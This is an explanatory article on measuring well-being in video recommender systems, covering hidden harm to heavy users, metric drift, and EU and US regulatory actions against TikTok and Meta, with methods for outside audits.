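An average can hide harm to heavy users, as it can to speakers of less common languages. If a new ranking cut viewing by three minutes a day for most people but raised it by 30 minutes for the heaviest 5%, average viewing would fall, and a team trying to reduce excessive use might think it had succeeded.

The team should identify heavy users from their viewing before the test began, because the new ranking may change who counts as one. It should also choose which groups to compare in advance. If it examined 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should run a second test to check any surprising result in an unplanned group. Results for minors need particular care, since children who gave a false age will appear among the adults.

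A proxy can also work for most people and fail for some. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for assessing proxy metrics, looks for groups in which a proxy points in the wrong direction even though it agrees with the true outcome overall. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that, in film and music data, more novelty stopped helping people with short histories sooner than it stopped helping others, which the overall figures did not show. A platform that adds variety for everyone should therefore report results for new users separately.

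### When later launches wear the aim away

After a successful launch, other teams keep changing the system. If each change lowers satisfaction by 0.1%, too little for its own test to detect, 20 changes will lower it by about 2%.

An ethical term can also lose influence even if its weight stays the same, as in the earlier example where a better watch-time model changed the top video. A new source of candidates can have a similar effect. Meta's *NEXT* added such a source and increased watch time, but that increase does not show whether an ethical term still has the same influence.

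YouTube's automatic weights, described earlier, prevent much of this drift. A team can also measure it by removing the ethical term for a small random group every few months, as Facebook did with its quality terms. If the removal changes the results less each time, the term is losing influence. The original holdout group can't isolate the term's influence, because it compares the old system with everything that has changed since.

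### Failures, signs and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender learns the wrong lesson from a well-being feature | The behaviour that the feature discourages rises, and stays higher after it ends | Withdraw the feature, then test it with responses kept out of the training data |
| The satisfaction model drifts | Fresh answers differ from predictions, even for random videos | Retrain on recent answers and survey small groups more often |
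| The measure rises but the aim does not | Predicted satisfaction rises while the outside survey stays flat | Reduce the weight on the prediction and add a measure with different errors |
| Creators adapt to the score | Cheap features spread without better ratings the next day | Give more weight to signals that are harder to inflate |
| Test groups affect each other | The control group changes, or the result depends on how many users are treated | Separate the groups' data, countries or creators |
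| The average hides a harmed minority | A guardrail metric fails in one group | Delay the launch and set a separate limit for that group |
| Later launches wear the aim away | Removing the ethical term makes less difference than before | Restore its influence and make every launch meet the same guardrail limits |

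## What regulators and courts demand, and how outsiders can check

Most recent rules for social platforms limit how long teenagers can use an app or require companies to check ages, and few concern how videos are ranked. The most demanding ranking rules are in the European Union, where regulators now argue that ranking by viewing time can break the law. In the United States, lawsuits and settlements have changed the features around the feed more than the order of the videos in it.

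### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Four articles of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, apply directly to recommenders.

| Duty | Which platforms | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of the ranking in plain language, and any options for changing them (Article 27) | All except the smallest | The company need not publish weights |
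| Assess the serious risks that the recommender creates, and reduce them (Articles 34 and 35) | Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | How much risk is acceptable |
| Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (Article 38) | The same large platforms | What that version ranks by, and whether it is the default |

Article 27 requires a company to name its most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A reader may still learn very little from this, because a company could list satisfaction while giving it too small a weight to matter, as in the earlier example with three videos.

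Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A satisfaction model does this too, because it predicts each viewer's answers from their history. A platform that replaced watch time with predicted satisfaction would therefore still have to offer a feed without profiling.

Articles 34 and 35 are the most relevant to a redesign because they concern results. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that a safeguard against repetitive feeds is effective only if people receive fewer and shorter runs of harmful recommendations. TikTok's 2025 risk report does not show whether this happens. It describes "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos, but not how much repetition they allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos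 it had removed. But dispersion applies to videos the rules permit, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and published its first findings on the design of the feed two years later. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. Most of the changes it proposes are to the interface. The last is "adapting its recommender system", and the Commission gives no detail on how to do this.

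The findings of 6 November 2026 are about the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it they receive. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day may be harmful even if a single one is not.

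A simple calculation shows how such a feed can form. Suppose 2% of a viewer's feed is about dieting, and she watches those videos 1.5 times as long as others. If each update multiplies the odds of a dieting video by 1.5, then after n updates

odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × 1.5ⁿ

The share of dieting videos reaches 13% after five updates and 54% after ten, even though her interest in them has not grown. If she then presses "not interested" and the system halves the odds of a dieting video, the share falls to 37%. Two updates later it is 57%, higher than before she pressed the button.

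The model is invented and leaves out dispersion, but it fits the Commission's complaint about TikTok's controls. Officials told Martin that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. They also consider the dispersion models ineffective.

According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission's examples of necessary changes in press release IP/26/2361 are for TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. News reports differ on whether TikTok must stop using viewing time or give more weight to what users say they want, but the Commission asks for both. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article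 by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, gives the same account of the release and notes that the release does not specify the tests.

These are the Commission's views at this stage of the investigation, not orders. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any decision. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It described the Commission's statements in November as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", as quoted by Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* *Design Change?*

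If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The Commission could also order interim measures before it finishes its investigation, but it has not done so.

### What disabling viewing time would involve

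Viewing time can enter a recommender as a term in the scoring formula, as a label the models learn to predict, or as an input that helps predict something else. It is easy to remove from the formula, but removing it as an input could damage the satisfaction models that would replace it. Meta's survey model for Reels, for example, relies on predictions of behaviour.

The Commission's first two examples could therefore conflict. If "indicator" covers every use of viewing time, TikTok would have much less information for estimating what most viewers would say. If it covers only the formula, viewing time could still affect recommendations indirectly, because a model that has learned that long viewing usually precedes a "satisfied" answer will favour whatever a person watches for longest.

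Disabling viewing time as a signal would also not prevent every rabbit hole, because a viewer who presses like on sad videos could still receive more of them. The Commission objects to how TikTok interprets likes as well as watching. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people sometimes like a video because they want its subject to get more attention, not because they want to see more of it themselves. Limiting repetition, as YouTube does for teenagers, would address the harm more directly, whichever signal caused it.

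The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" could make the rule very weak, because a platform might comply by adding one survey prediction with a weight too small to change the order of most videos. A stronger rule would require the platform to show how much the feed changes when it removes the explicit signals.

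### The American verdict and settlements

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. The jury found that Meta had knowingly designed its apps to be addictive to children and teenagers, according to TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*. Thousands of similar cases were pending. A verdict on one person's injuries gives companies a financial reason to change their products, but it does not establish which signals a feed may use to rank videos.

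Meta's agreement with 51 attorneys general is more specific. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that Meta denied the allegations and that the judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026, within hours of its filing. The settlement took effect the next day, starting a six-month period for product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

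The settlement's main term on ranking gives under-18s the option of a non-personalised feed. Meta must show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off the personalised feed and autoplay, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. Parents can make the non-personalised feed the default, as the privacy group EPIC notes, but the engagement ranking stays on unless a parent or teenager changes it.

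Other terms take effect only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. The default daily limit for teenagers would then fall from two hours to one, and the night-time block would grow from six hours to nine, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta would also pay the states about $5 billion more. This condition partly addresses the risk that a company acting alone may lose viewers to its competitors. But the conditional terms concern time, so they give no company a reason to change its scoring formula. The Daily Journal reported that the judge questioned whether the conditional payments would ever be triggered.

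TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026. Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that TikTok will pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. Commission officials said that the Alabama agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. A platform that met either American settlement's terms could therefore still fail to satisfy the Commission.

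### Is a non-personalised feed better for the viewer?

Switching to a feed that ignores her behaviour may help a user caught in a rabbit hole of dieting videos, because that feed cannot keep adding them in response to what she watches. Switching will not help much, however, if the new feed consists of accounts she follows and most of them are about dieting.

The case is weaker for most other viewers. Facebook's chronological feed reduced use and showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. On an app where people follow few accounts, the platform would have to rank by something else, such as popularity in the viewer's country. YouTube tried this in 2008 with its "Trending" page, which few people watched. A non-personalised feed also cannot adjust to a viewer's preference for long documentaries, even if she states it.

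Turning off profiling is therefore a useful way out but a poor substitute for a better ranking. A feed built on the preferences users state explicitly would still be personalised. Dittmer, writing about Amnesty International's research, argues that such feeds should be the default instead of an option hidden in the settings.

The effect of an opt-in also depends on how many people use it. When TikTok and Instagram left similar tools off by default, fewer than 2% of users had them on. If 2% of teenagers switched and each gained 0.2 standard deviations in well-being, the average gain across all teenagers would be 0.004 standard deviations. Meta's prompts may do better than a buried setting because users don't have to look for them. That depends on the prompts' wording and on whether the two choices are equally prominent, which the auditor could test. Parental defaults will miss teenagers whose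 parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them, a group the judge raised during the hearing.

### Do the free-speech objections hold?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts what American governments can require of a feed. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states used a lawsuit to obtain limits on speech that they could not have imposed by law. Meta had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so it agreed under pressure. Kosseff adds that Meta cannot give up its users' rights.

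The objection is strongest where the settlement covers specific topics. For instance, the settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to material about eating disorders and "risky stunts", which could also hide useful advice. The objection is much weaker against an optional feed, because viewers choose whether to use it and nobody loses access to any post.

A ban on using viewing time would fall between the two. It would not target any subject or opinion, but it would change what people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about content because they give the feed "a particular expressive quality". The majority said that it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A company that ranks videos only by how much people are predicted to watch has a weaker claim to be expressing anything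 than one that promotes accurate or constructive videos. American governments may therefore find it easier to restrict engagement signals than to require a platform to adopt particular ethical aims.

Courts have not yet settled what platforms must do. In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked the part of California's SB 976 that restricted like counts for minors, but did not block the law's limits on personalised feeds. Meta (2025) then filed its own complaint, arguing that those limits violate the First Amendment.

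Settlements avoid such rulings, at least for a time. Keller objects that settlements give the people affected, including children, no real opportunity to challenge the terms. This is a good reason to prefer legislation, even for someone who likes those terms. The First Amendment does not apply to the Commission's case, which will depend on whether the risks are real and the remedies proportionate.

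### Three ways to check from outside

A regulator, journalist or researcher who wants to verify a redesign has three main sources of evidence.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to a known pattern of behaviour | How many real people behave that way, and whether they suffer harm |
| Donated data | What real volunteers saw | People who do not volunteer, and videos the system considered but did not show |
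| Audit with internal access | The formula, unpublished experiments and results for all users | Anything the company does not record or the auditor may not publish |

Outsiders can run test accounts without the company's cooperation. In Amnesty's research, an account that started with a few sad videos was receiving a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This shows that the feed can go wrong quickly, but a researcher chose what the account watched, so the test doesn't measure what share of teenagers this happens to.

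Researchers could test the Commission's remedy with pairs of new accounts. They would give both accounts in a pair the same settings and press no buttons on either, but play dieting videos to the end on one and skip them on the other. If the first account then received more dieting videos across many pairs, viewing time would still be affecting the feed, whatever the company had removed from its formula. Many pairs would be needed because two identical accounts can receive different videos by chance.

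The Commission's investigators, advised by mental health specialists and system designers, examined roughly 20,000 videos. One official told Martin that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This secrecy is reasonable during an investigation, but it prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests and leaves other companies unsure what tests they would have to pass.

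Donated data comes from real users. People in the EU can request a copy of the data a platform holds about them and pass it to researchers, and Mozilla's volunteers donated data through a browser extension. Donated data can easily miss rare harms. If one viewer in 200 has a dangerously repetitive feed, a random sample of 500 people has an 8% chance of including none of these viewers. Volunteers are also self-selected, and someone in distress may be less likely to take part.

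Scraping public data can supplement both methods, but SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to such data. The Act also requires large platforms to arrange an independent audit every year and lets approved researchers apply for internal data.

Internal access can reveal things that no test account would find. A TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, showed that the company had withheld a protection against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. A 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in that group. His case shows that a control group can leave vulnerable people without a safeguard, though it does not establish that the protection would have saved him. Companies should keep minors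 out of control groups for safety features and stop the comparison once the benefit is clear.

Meta's settlement gives its auditor access to staff, systems, internal documents and raw data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta must correct any "material weakness" the auditor finds but doesn't have to follow its other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and researchers would then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the data.

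The auditor also checks only whether Meta follows the terms of the agreement. Those terms leave the default ranking in place, so Meta could pass every audit without improving its feed. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified for the states, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should be required to achieve results, with independent measurement of the harm young people experience.

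### Evidence to ask for

An outsider assessing a platform's claim that it has redesigned its ranking should ask for:

- **The formula's inputs and their influence.** The company should list the signals used at each stage and show how much the feed changes when it removes each important one.
- **Every relevant experiment.** The results should include failures, confidence intervals, the length of each test and the guardrail limits set beforehand.
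- **Exposure among the worst-affected users.** For sensitive subjects, the most useful figures are the length of runs and the weekly share of the feed among the most exposed 1% and 10%, with minors reported separately.
- **The lasting effect of controls.** The company should report how much unwanted material viewers receive a day, a week and a month after they press "not interested".
- **Outcomes measured outside the app.** Surveys should include people who have left and cover regret, sleep and well-being, with response rates for each group.
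- **A dated record of changes.** Without one, nobody can tell whether the system that passed an audit is the one viewers use now.
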